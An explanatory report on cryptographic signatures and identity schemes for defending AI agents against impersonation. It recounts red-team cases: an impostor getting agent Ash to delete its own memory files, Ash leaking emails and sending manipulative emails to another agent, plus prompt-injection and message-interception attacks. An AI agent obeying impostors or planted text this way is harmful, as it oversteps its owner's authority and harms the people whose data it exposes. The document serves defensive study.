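# Cryptographic signatures and agent identity as defenses against impersonation

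## How agents receive instructions and how attackers impersonate the people and agents they trust

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and credentials, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. People direct agents through chat, email or a programming interface, and agents also send messages to one another. An attacker who impersonates a trusted sender may therefore get an agent to delete files, give away private data or contact other people in its owner's name. Cryptographic signatures and identity systems defend against this by letting the receiver of a message check who sent it. Email providers have run similar checks for years, and their results give some idea of what to expect for agents.

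### The owner-spoofing case

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), a laboratory study, shows how little effort such an impersonation can take. The study used six agents set up with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging channels, memory and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, files that persisted between conversations and a connection to the chat platform Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents.

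One of the agents, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, who had no authority over Ash, kept asking it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This also failed, because Discord gives every account a user ID that stays the same when the display name changes, and Ash noticed that the ID wasn't Chris's.

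Then the researcher, still using the owner's name, opened a new private channel with Ash. Ash could not see the earlier exchange there or the warning signs it had already noticed, and it accepted the display name and the tone of the messages as enough to identify its owner. It complied with an order to shut down and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of interactions with people. The impostor also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access.

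The attacker needed no password or technical skill. Ash's standing instructions named an owner but gave the model no way to verify a person's claim to be that owner. Shapira and colleagues propose adding the owner's permanent user ID to those instructions so that the agent can compare IDs in every channel. They call this a partial fix because it works only inside Discord, and other services that the agent takes messages from may not provide a stable identifier.

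The study establishes little beyond the existence of the problem. It was exploratory, and Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Several of the researchers tried and failed to spoof the owner before one succeeded through a private channel. The setup was less strict than OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's channels. The team also gave the agents unrestricted access to the command line and let them rewrite their own instructions. The case involved only one agent running on one model, Kimi K2.5.

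In the same study, the attackers often had no need to impersonate anyone. Researchers with no authority over the agents asked them to run commands, transfer files and disclose emails, and the agents mostly complied unless the request looked openly harmful. Ash gave one such researcher, who said the matter was urgent, a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Proof of identity would have changed nothing, since he never claimed to be the owner. Authentication helps only if the agent, or the software around it, treats the owner differently from a stranger. Ash did this in the spoofing case, at least for the more alarming requests, which is why the attacker had to pose as "Chris".

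### What an agent reads

An agent has two main parts, the model and the harness, which is the ordinary software that delivers messages to the model and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* similarly defines the agent as the model plus everything that lets it act, and the harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. The division matters for security because a harness can compare two user IDs and get the same answer every time, while a model's answer depends on everything else in its context.

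A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts, and an operator is whoever configures and runs it. Chris was both, but in a commercial product they are usually different parties. For example, a travel company might operate a booking agent that acts for a customer. Usage varies between developers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, counts Anthropic, the operators who build on its models and the end users as "principals".

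When somebody sends an agent a message, the harness adds it to a text that already contains the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts how the sequence continues. If the continuation is a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. So an email the agent opens ends up in the same sequence as the owner's instructions.

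Developers use labels to separate the operator's instructions from the user's messages and from tool output, and they train models to give some of these more authority than others. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the model has to learn to respect them. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this to the old telephone network, where control commands travelled on the same channel as voices and a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Telephone companies ended this in the 1980s with a standard that moved the commands to a separate channel, but language models have no such channel.

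Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker puts instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. An applicant with no access to the recruiter's system can hide a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a field meant for data. Web developers can reliably prevent it with a form of query in which the database never treats the field's contents as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete remedy, because a model makes no underlying distinction between data and instructions.

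Experiments suggest that a text's style affects which source a model assigns to it more than its label does. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes classifiers trained to detect that assignment from a model's internal activity. Text in a user's style registered mostly as the user's, even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from about 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion about the source to 70% where they found the most.

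More recent models are also vulnerable. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) found that text planted in a tool's output could pass for a user message with every model tested, when it imitated both the style of a user and the formatting of a conversation. The tests favoured the attacker, who could insert any text without the filtering that a real tool might apply. In the Discord study, however, an agent dismissed all the fake configuration commands and fake authority tags that a researcher sent it, in more than 14 variations. That is encouraging, but an attacker who can keep rewording the message needs only one version to work.

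An attacker can therefore fake a sender at two points. The fake Chris deceived Ash about which account a message came from. A line hidden in a web page can make a model mistake that line for the user's text, even when the harness correctly identifies the web page as the source. Checking the sender's account does not by itself prevent this second mistake.

### Impersonation and compromised senders

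Impersonation means sending a message that the receiver is meant to believe came from someone else. It happens between agents as well as between people and agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari), a review of 85 papers published between 2023 and 2025, lists it among the new attack channels that open up once agents work together. The remedy is to ask for something the impostor cannot copy, which rules out display names, writing styles and any password the impostor has read.

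Public-key cryptography lets people sign messages in a way that is harder to forge. A program generates a pair of large numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the message. Nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, so someone without the private key cannot produce a signature that passes the check.

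Chris could have stored his public key in Ash's harness on the first day and set the harness to reject any order to shut down or delete files unless he had signed it. The harness would then have rejected the impostor's order, even if it came under Chris's name and matched his writing style. Shapira and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably authenticate instructions because the model can't distinguish them from data, and they count the spoofing of Chris among the attacks that exploit this. Their argument seems right when a model judges a message by its text, but it seems too strong for the spoofing case, because a harness can check a signature before the model reads the message.

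The other way a hostile instruction can arrive under a trusted name is through a compromised sender. The sender's identity is genuine, but an attacker controls its behavior or its signing key. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) groups attackers who tamper with identity credentials and attackers who hijack the identifiers of legitimate agents together as "agent spoofing". The two are worth distinguishing because a message from a hijacked agent can carry valid credentials.

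Ash became a compromised sender during the study. A researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on a public website, where the researcher could keep editing it. He later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. On one of these, a "security test day", Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time at first, but the researcher reworded the text after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It sent manipulative emails to another agent, Flux, and, without being told to, shared the link to the constitution with other agents.

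An identity check by Flux would have found nothing wrong with those emails. They came from Ash's real account, and if Ash had signed its mail, the signatures would have been valid.

Hostile instructions can travel from agent to agent. An attacker plants text where one agent will read it, and that agent follows the text and writes to a second agent from its own account. The second agent has good reason to trust the first, so it may act on the message and write to a third. Each forwarded message has a genuine sender, so the attacker has to deceive only the first agent, whereas an impostor who relies on forged names has to forge one for each receiver. Hossain and colleagues warn that such attacks can cascade through many agents without anyone noticing. The Discord study shows only the early links of such a chain. Ash passed the instructions on, but Shapira and colleagues describe its emails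 to Flux as just an attempt.

The two routes can also combine. After the two weeks ended, a researcher again posed as Chris by the private-channel method. She invented an emergency in which a man was trying to harm Chris, and told Ash to warn all of its email contacts. Ash sent the accusation to its whole mailing list and beyond, and within minutes recipients were asking the researcher about it. A signature check on orders from "Chris" would have stopped this at the start. Checking signatures on Ash's emails would not have exposed the false accusation, because Ash really had sent them.

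Signatures thus address impersonation directly, but it is less clear whether they help against a compromised sender. In another episode from the study, a researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, from his own address. He claimed to be their owner, Andy, and wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. The agents rejected this false story, but only after messaging Andy's Discord account and accepting the reply, "I am still me, your creator." An intruder in control of the account would have sent much the same reply, and could have signed it if he also held Andy's private key.

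## What a digital signature proves about a message

Chris could have signed his orders to Ash using a signature scheme, which consists of three algorithms. The first generates a private key and a matching public key from random bits. The second computes a signature from the private key and a message. The third takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns "valid" or "invalid". An agent's harness would run all three.

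### The security property

Cryptographers consider a signature scheme secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. They assume that the attacker has the public key and can have the signer sign any other messages, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. This property, called existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, is now a standard requirement. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) presented a scheme with this property, based on the difficulty of factoring large integers.

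The definition assumes that the attacker has a lot of help, which suits agents because they often reply to anyone who writes to them. An attacker could send a thousand emails to an agent that signs its replies and largely dictate what the replies contain. The thousand signatures would not help him forge a signature on another message. But a scheme that meets the definition offers no protection if he persuades the agent to sign the message he wants.

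*Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. Ed25519 works with points on an elliptic curve, where adding two points gives another point on the curve. One point, G, is public and the same for everyone. Adding s copies of G together gives the point sG. A computer can calculate sG quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from sG.

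- To generate keys, the program picks 32 random bytes as the private key. It hashes them, which means passing them through a function that turns any input into a random-looking output of fixed length, here 64 bytes. The first half of the output, after a few fixed adjustments, is a secret number s. The public key is the point P = sG, which fits into 32 bytes.
- To sign, the program hashes the second half of that output together with the message to get a number r, and computes the point R = rG. It then hashes R, P and the message to get a number h, and computes S = r + hs (keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime). The signature is the pair R and S, 64 bytes in all.
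- To verify, the receiver computes h again from R, P and the message, and checks that SG = R + hP. The standard multiplies both sides by 8, which makes no difference to the idea.

A genuine signature passes because SG = rG + hsG, which is R + hP. A forger has to find an R and an S that fit without knowing s. The forger could pick S first and try to solve for R, but h depends on R, so each new R changes the equation. Altering one character of a signed message also changes h, so the old signature fails.

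The number r must stay secret and differ from message to message. If a signer used the same r for two messages, anyone could subtract one value of S from the other and solve for s. Ed25519 computes r from the message and the private key, so signers do not need a fresh random number for each message.

Josefsson and Liusvaara put the strength of Ed25519 at around 128 bits, meaning that an attacker would need about 2^128 operations to break it. They add that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break it. In *The Provable Security of Ed25519* (2021), Brendel, Cremers and colleagues noted that nobody had yet given detailed proofs that the scheme has the properties people expect of it, although TLS 1.3, SSH and Signal all used slightly different versions of it.

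### An order to pay an invoice

Suppose agent A handles a company's purchasing and tells agent B, which can make bank transfers, to pay an invoice. A's harness builds the message from five fields and computes one signature over all of them. B's harness already holds A's public key.

| Signed field | Content in this example | Attack it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Agent A | Forgery |
| Recipient | Agent B | Redirection |
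| Time | 7 October 2026, 09:14 UTC | Replay, after a few minutes |
| One-use number | A long random number | Replay, within those minutes |
| Body | Pay invoice 4417, €2,300, to the account ending 0921 | Alteration |

In the simplest case, an attacker on the network alters the message. If he replaces the account number in the body with his own, or changes any other field, verification fails because the signature no longer matches the message.

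In a forgery, the attacker writes a new message, puts "Agent A" in the sender field and signs it with his own key. Agent B's harness looks up the key it has stored for agent A, and the signature does not verify against that key. The harness must use the stored key because, if it used a public key enclosed in the message, the attacker could enclose his own and pass the check.

A replay is harder to catch because the attacker changes nothing. He records the genuine order and sends it again the next day. The signature is still valid, so a harness that checked only the signature would pay the invoice twice. B's harness therefore keeps a list of the one-use numbers it has received and refuses repeats. The time field keeps this list from growing forever, because if the harness rejects any message more than five minutes old, it can delete each number soon after its message reaches that age.

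To illustrate the redirection, suppose the company also has an agent C, which pays a subsidiary's bills and takes orders from A. Within the five minutes, the attacker sends C a copy of A's order to B. The signature is valid, the time is recent, and C has never seen the one-use number. C's harness has a reason to refuse the order only because the recipient field names B.

The signature covers only the bytes of the message, not anything they refer to. If the body read "pay the invoice at this link", someone who could edit the linked page could change the account number, and the signature would still be valid. Ash's "constitution" was a document of this sort. A's harness can close this gap by including a hash of the invoice in the body, since an edited invoice would no longer match that hash.

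### Bearer credentials and the Moltbook leak

Many agents identify themselves with a bearer credential instead, usually an API key or an access token. The harness sends the secret itself with every request, and the service accepts requests from anyone who presents that secret. So the secret can leak from any server that receives it and from any log or database that stores it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys. A shared key doesn't identify which agent made a request.

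Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, went viral in January 2026. At the end of that month, the cloud-security firm Wiz looked through the code the site sends to every visitor's browser and within minutes found a key to the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that developers can safely publish such a key if they set rules about who may see which rows of the database. Moltbook's developer had set none. Fortune (2026) reported that anyone on the internet could read from the database and write to it without logging in.

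The database contained the API tokens of 1.5 million agents, including the best-known accounts on the site. Anyone who copied a token could post and send messages as that agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the token as effectively an agent's proof of identity. Wiz also found 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI API keys in plain text. Those keys are bearer credentials too, so the leak also exposed accounts at OpenAI, which had nothing to do with Moltbook. Moltbook's maintainer closed the last hole a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

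If each agent had instead kept a private key on its own machine and signed its posts, Moltbook would have needed to store only public keys, and someone who copied all 1.5 million of them could not have signed a post as any agent. A harness that checked the author's signature would also have rejected any post altered without the author's private key. Wiz showed on a live post that it could rewrite existing posts without any agent's token, even after the first repairs had blocked access to the tokens.

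An attacker with write access could have got around this by replacing an agent's public key in the database with his own. Other agents would have been safe only if they got public keys from somewhere the attacker could not edit.

Signing keys would not have protected the private messages or the 35,000 email addresses that Wiz found in Moltbook's database, because signing data does not conceal it. They also would not have shown who was behind the accounts. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and Moltbook had no way to check whether a post came from an AI or from a person with a script. Signatures would not have distinguished the two, because a script can sign posts as well as an agent can.

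### Proof of possession

A service can make stolen tokens useless by also requiring proof that whoever presents a token holds a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines a way to do this within OAuth, the standard many web services use to issue access tokens to other programs.

The client, which here would be the agent's harness, generates a key pair and attaches a signed proof when it requests a token. The server ties the token it issues to the public key, for example by writing a hash of the key into the token. Every later request must carry the token and a new proof, which is a signed record of the request type, its destination web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature, confirms that the key is the one tied to the token, and compares the remaining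 fields with the request.

A thief who finds the token in a log cannot produce a proof to go with it. If he has also copied a proof, he can use it only for the same type of request to the same address, and only until it expires. Fett and colleagues recommend that a proof last only seconds or minutes.

A DPoP proof has most of the fields of agent A's order to B, but it lacks the body. For a payment request, it would cover the address of the payment service but not the amount or the account. Fett and colleagues left the body out because software can write the same web request in several slightly different ways, and both sides would have to agree on one exact form before they could sign and check it. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect the rest of the request, though developers may add further fields to the proof. It therefore protects an agent's access to a service from token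 thieves, but it doesn't give the receiver a signed copy of the instruction.

Fett and colleagues describe two practical problems that would also affect signed orders between agents. One is that several servers may answer at the same address without sharing a list of used identifiers, so each could accept the same proof once. Similarly, three copies of agent B with separate lists could pay the invoice three times.

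The other problem is that the signer can write any time in a proof. A bank employee could generate proofs with future dates on a computer at the bank, take them home and use them on a machine that doesn't hold the key. To prevent this, the service can send the client an unpredictable value and require it in the next proof, so that nobody can prepare the proof in advance. Agent B could likewise send A a random number and accept only an order that contains it, though this requires an extra exchange of messages. This still doesn't stop malicious code running inside the client, because such code can use the key without stealing it.

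### Shared-key codes and mutual TLS

A message authentication code does a similar job to a signature, but both sides hold the same secret key. Agent A computes the code from the key and the message, and agent B repeats the calculation and compares the results. This lets B detect messages that outsiders have altered or forged. But B can compute valid codes too, so the code on a payment order could not settle a dispute about whether A sent the order or B invented it.

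Shared keys also become awkward in larger groups. If ten agents share one key, each can pose as any of the other nine. Giving each pair of agents its own key avoids this, but 100 agents would then need 4,950 shared keys, compared with 100 key pairs for signatures. Fett and colleagues do not allow shared-key codes in DPoP proofs.

Mutual TLS authenticates a connection. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both ends do so, each with a private key. The protocol then protects everything they send over that connection against alteration and replay. If agent A connects directly to agent B, mutual TLS may be all they need.

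Agents often communicate through an intermediary, such as a message queue, a chat platform or another agent. If A sends B an order through a relay, B's connection authenticates only the relay, so B has to trust the relay about who wrote the order and what it contained. A signature stays attached to the message through any number of relays, and an auditor can still check it a year later.

### Tampering with messages between agents

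He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested how much harm an attacker can do by intercepting messages between agents. In small teams of agents that solved problems together, the attacker could read and manipulate only the messages going to one member. It knew the team's task, but not how the team was organized or which models it used.

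The attacker was itself a language model. It read each message meant for the victim and sent the victim instructions written to fit the conversation. Before each new round, it assessed how well its last instructions had worked and revised them.

He and colleagues built the teams with two software frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and linked the agents in a chain, in a tree, at random, or with every agent connected to every other. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in biology and physics and two sets of programming problems. One version of the attack was meant to make the team shift its answer four letters along, so that A became E, or add a function to its code that scanned the names of the user's files. The other was meant to make the team refuse to answer at all.

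The attacker obtained the specific behavior in 40.7% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the task, the framework and the links between agents, and obtained refusals in 63.8% to 99.3%. The attacker succeeded in planting the extra function at least 73.1% of the time, and He and colleagues suggest that the other agents accepted it because the program still did its job. A changed answer was easier to notice. Chains were generally the most vulnerable because each agent depends on what the previous one passes on.

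The team also attacked two existing systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. Against MetaGPT, a chain with no error-catching step, the file-scanning and answer-shifting type of attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases. Against ChatDev, it never succeeded when the victim played the chief executive or chief product officer, but succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases when the victim played the technology officer or programmer. He and colleagues attributed the failed attacks to ChatDev's stricter rules about what each phase must produce.

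These rates are a poor guide to current systems, because the main experiments ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which arrangement some of the Camel results belong to, so the ranges are more reliable than the individual figures. The experiment's setup still shows where signatures would fit.

He et al. did not test signatures, but their attacker had no access to the agents, so it would not have had the agents' private keys. If every agent had signed its messages and every harness had rejected any without a valid signature, the victim would never have read the attacker's instructions. This would have stopped both versions of the attack in the form tested, provided the signatures also covered the recipient, the time and a one-use number. Otherwise, the attacker could have replayed genuine messages from earlier in the conversation.

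A signature check also has an advantage over asking the victim to be more suspicious, because its result does not depend on how persuasive the message is. In AutoGen's tree arrangement, the attacker shifted the team's biology answers 19.5% of the time with its least persuasive instructions and 40.7% of the time with its most persuasive.

An attacker in this position could still stop a team from working by discarding its messages. Signatures cannot recover those messages, although a team that numbers its messages would notice the gap. The team also has to check signatures at the link where the attacker is, because a victim that has accepted a false instruction will put valid signatures on its own later messages.

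### What agent B can conclude

As long as the signature scheme remains unbroken, a valid signature on the invoice order establishes that someone able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes. The key is agent A's only if B obtained the right public key. B's harness compares the signed fields with its own name, its clock and its list of used numbers to confirm that the order names B as its recipient, carries a recent time and has not arrived before. Even if every check succeeds, the invoice may be fraudulent, and the time is the signer's own claim.

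## What an agent's identity refers to and how a key is tied to it

Agent B's harness checked the invoice order against a public key it had stored under the name "agent A". Somebody first had to decide what that name refers to and verify that the key belonged to it. Both steps are harder for agents than for people, because an operator can copy an agent, replace the model it runs on or rewrite its instructions without changing its key.

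### What the name "agent A" could refer to

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish a model, an agent and a workload. The model is the trained weights and the architecture that uses them, so two companies running the same weights are running the same model. An agent is a model configured with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools and credentials. A workload, or instance, is one copy of the agent running on a particular machine. A name can also refer to the operator. Agents have no legal personality, so anyone who wants their money back has to find the operator or some other person or company behind the agent.

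To decide whether to pay the invoice, B mostly needs to know that the order came from the company's purchasing agent. If the invoice turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator will also want to know which instance signed the order and which model and prompt it used.

*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an "agent passport", a signed record with separate fields for several of these things. The example passport, for a "procurement-bot" much like agent A, contains the bot's public key, its software version, the issuer's name, the person it acts for and an expiry date three months after issue. The receiver can decide which fields matter for a given request. The framework is a single-author draft with no official standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols.

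### Copies, new models and edited prompts

Three ordinary changes leave agent A the same in some of these senses of identity but different in others. In each case A keeps its name and key, so B's signature check gives the same result as before.

| What the operator does | Model | Configured agent | Running instance | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a hundred copies | Same | Same | A hundred different ones | Same |
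| Replaces the model overnight | Different | Different, but in the same role | May be the same | Same |
| Edits the system prompt | Same | Different | May be the same | Same |

If a hundred copies of agent A share one private key, B cannot tell them apart. This may not matter for a single invoice, since the company is responsible for every copy. But if an attacker takes over one copy, the logs will show only that "agent A" ordered the payments, and the company can't revoke the key without cutting off the other 99. Spending limits can also fail. If each copy tracks its own limit of €5,000 a day, the hundred copies can spend €500,000 a day.

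Sharif's draft therefore requires instances that run at the same time to have distinct identities, and a way to revoke one without revoking the rest. To do this, the operator can have each instance generate its own key pair when it starts, and can then sign a short-lived statement that names both the agent and the instance. An attacker could still copy an instance's private key. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without tying it to hardware.

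How much replacing the model matters depends on what B was relying on. The company's obligation to pay its suppliers has not changed, so B has no reason to treat agent A as a stranger. But if B trusted A partly because an auditor had tested how well it spots fake invoices, those results apply to the old model. A credential that includes test results should therefore specify the version tested and expire when the operator changes the model.

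Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to put a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity record, so that changing the model would invalidate the identity. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, object that an operator could register one model and run another without the record revealing the switch. In addition to using the hash, they propose comparing the agent's behavior over time with what its registered model should produce.

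*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the program itself as the identity. The agent registers a commitment to its code, similar to a hash, and must later supply a zero-knowledge proof that it is running that code. Such a proof convinces the receiver that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. This would catch an operator who substitutes a different program. However, many agents call a model over the internet, and the company that provides it keeps the weights secret. The agents' operators therefore cannot hash the weights, and a proof about the agent's own program would not by itself cover the model.

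An edited prompt can change an agent's conduct as much as a new model can. Otsuka and colleagues locate most identity-related vulnerabilities in prompts, tools and credentials, which attackers can tamper with while the model stays the same. If somebody deletes the line "pay only approved suppliers" from agent A's instructions, Lin and colleagues' system should detect the deletion, because it compares the agent's configuration with a registered version.

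The hash would also change after harmless edits. Operators often insert the date or a customer's name into a prompt, and some agents, including Ash, can rewrite their own instructions. An operator could hash only the fixed rules, but that would leave the rest unchecked. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email might have the same effect as deleting the line, without altering any registered file.

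It seems best to have the name refer to an operator's agent in a particular role and to put the instance and version in separate signed fields. B could then readily accept a new copy but ask for new test results after a change of model. If the name depended on a hash of everything, B would have to treat agent A as a new agent every time a typo was corrected.

### SPIFFE certificates for running software

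The company could type agent A's public key into B's harness by hand, but this becomes impractical with thousands of agents. The usual solution is a certificate, in which an issuer signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. A receiver that has the issuer's public key can check any certificate from that issuer, so it needs one key in advance instead of thousands. However, it has to trust the issuer to check each name before signing.

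Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for giving such certificates to running software, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. Otsuka and colleagues describe the process:

1. An administrator registers a name for the agent and lists the properties its process must have, such as a particular user account on the machine or an exact version of its packaged software.
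2. When the agent's process asks for a certificate, a small SPIRE program on the same machine inspects the process and compares it with the list.
3. If the properties match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate that ties the registered name to a public key.
4. The agent uses the certificate and the matching private key to open a mutual TLS connection, and each side checks the other's certificate.

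The agent does not need a password or an API key to get its first certificate, because SPIRE identifies it by inspecting its properties. Another program on the same machine can't get agent A's certificate just by requesting it, because that program's properties would not match the list. The receiver has to trust the administrator who wrote the list, the SPIRE server that signs certificates, and the machine or cloud service that reports the properties.

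Ramil and colleagues point out that SPIFFE identifies infrastructure, not the model. If the administrator's list includes the exact software package and the prompt is part of it, SPIRE won't issue a certificate after someone edits the prompt. But if the harness loads the prompt from a database or calls a model elsewhere, SPIRE can't detect changes to that prompt or model.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has applied the idea to the problem of copies. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview in which AWS gives separate identities to agents that share one access role, so a company can trace actions to individual workloads. The agents can identify themselves to outside services with certificates that follow the SPIFFE specification. The preview covers only two AWS services. Otsuka and colleagues report one larger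 deployment, at the payments company Block, which uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production.

Mutual TLS does not carry the agent's name past a relay, so an IETF draft called AIMS would also have the agent sign a new token for each request, much as DPoP does. AIMS too is an individual submission, and in April 2026 its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

### Agent Cards

SPIFFE works best inside one organization, or between organizations that have agreed to accept each other's issuers. Agents that meet for the first time need another way to learn each other's keys. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) uses an Agent Card, a file that the operator publishes at a standard location on its website. The card lists the agent's name, the address where it receives messages, its skills and the authentication methods it accepts.

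The operator may sign the card. Another agent downloads it, checks the signature with the operator's public key and sends its request to the address on the card. That agent has to find out separately whether the key and the website belong to the company it wants to deal with.

A more serious limit is that the operator also writes everything in the card. An attacker could register a domain that resembles a supplier's, describe his agent as the supplier's accounts department, and validly sign the card with his own key. Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for the model's origin or the agent's behavior, so an operator can publish any card it likes.

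A card can mislead even when the name on it is correct. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which a malicious agent abused its card to win most of the tasks on offer without breaking authentication. If an agent assigns work according to the skills listed on cards, it is relying on unchecked claims.

A registry could make lookalike names easier to catch. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists a proposal from GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names, for an Agent Name Service based on domains. Receivers could look up an agent and see which domain it is tied to, but this wouldn't show that the domain's owner is honest or that the agent has the skills its card lists. For that, the receiver would need a signed statement from somebody who has checked.

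### Web Bot Auth

Many agents also visit ordinary websites. A browser or bot normally identifies itself with a line of text that anyone can copy, so a site can't rely on it to recognize a particular company's agents. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the IETF, replaces that line with a signature.

The company that provides the agent publishes its public keys on its own domain. The agent's software signs parts of each web request and includes a pointer to those keys. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature to identify which provider sent the request. The website's operator has to trust that the domain belongs to the provider and that the provider has kept its private keys safe.

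Biometric Update adds that the protocol does not establish whether the agent's user authorized a particular action. A provider's signature also does not identify the user. One provider may run agents for millions of people, and a shopper and a thief using the same service would both send validly signed requests.

### Decentralized identifiers and AgentDID

A decentralized identifier, or DID, is a name that its owner creates without asking a central authority. A public document lists the identifier's keys, and only someone with an authorized private key can change the document. This proves control of the identifier but doesn't reveal who created it. Issuers add information that others can rely on by signing verifiable credentials, which are statements about the holder such as "this company operates the agent".

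Xu and colleagues combined the two in AgentDID, a prototype that works as follows:

1. The operator generates one key pair for managing the agent's identity and another for daily signing. It records the identifier and the public keys on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain.
2. The agent applies to issuers for credentials. An issuer confirms who controls the agent, tries out the tools it claims to have, runs benchmark tests and signs the results.
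3. Another agent that wants to verify this one sends it a random number. The agent signs a package containing the number and its credentials.
4. The verifier looks up the agent's public key on the blockchain and checks the signature and the number. It then checks that each credential names this agent, has not expired and comes from an issuer on the verifier's own list of trusted issuers.

After the identity check, the verifier can set the agent a small task, such as summarizing a text and using a tool to compute its hash, to see whether the agent is working and how quickly it responds. The two agents can also compare hashes of their conversation so far to check whether either has lost part of it.

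Xu and colleagues call the design "trustless". The verifier doesn't need a central identity provider, but it still has to trust the blockchain's records and every issuer on its list. The security proof assumes that issuers and the operators who set up agents do their jobs correctly.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, recording an identifier on an Ethereum test network took 15.37 seconds on average over 100 registrations. They estimated from past prices that it would have cost $0.88 on the main network. A full check of another agent took about 13.5 seconds, split roughly equally between the identity check and the small task. That time stayed about the same as the number of pairs checking each other at once rose from 1 to 50.

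The blockchain and the language model caused most of the delay, and the cryptography took little time. A bank agent could wait 13.5 seconds before a large transfer, but an agent that contacts hundreds of services an hour would have to reuse earlier results. The test also covered only fifty pairs, a small sample for a system that Xu and colleagues hope will serve millions of agents.

They did not test attacks, and some seem possible within the rules. An agent could pass the small task by forwarding it to a more capable agent. The proof defines readiness as behavior the verifier can observe from outside, so a successful imitation counts as readiness.

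AgentDID also handles the overnight change of model poorly. The issuer checks which model an agent uses by sending it a prompt and looking for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in the reply. The check works only for models that watermark their text, and the issuer runs it only when granting the credential. An operator who switched models the next day would still hold a valid credential until it expired.

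### Sybil attacks

None of these methods limits how many names one party can have. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities that others take for separate parties. Suppose agent B asks ten agents whether a new supplier is reliable and follows the majority. An attacker who runs six of them decides the answer, even though each of the six has its own key and valid signatures.

Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. They warn that swarms of cloned agents could manipulate markets and evade reputation systems. An agent with bad reviews could return under a new identity. At AgentDID's estimated price, 1,000 identifiers would cost about $880, and one for each of Moltbook's 1.5 million agents would cost about $1.3 million.

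Agent B could count owners instead of agents. On Moltbook, this would have cut the number of votes to about 17,000. It would also count the hundred honest copies of agent A as one vote. The attacker would then need to invent owners, which is harder if somebody checks them. In Lin and colleagues' design, people must have their real-world identity verified before they can register agents.

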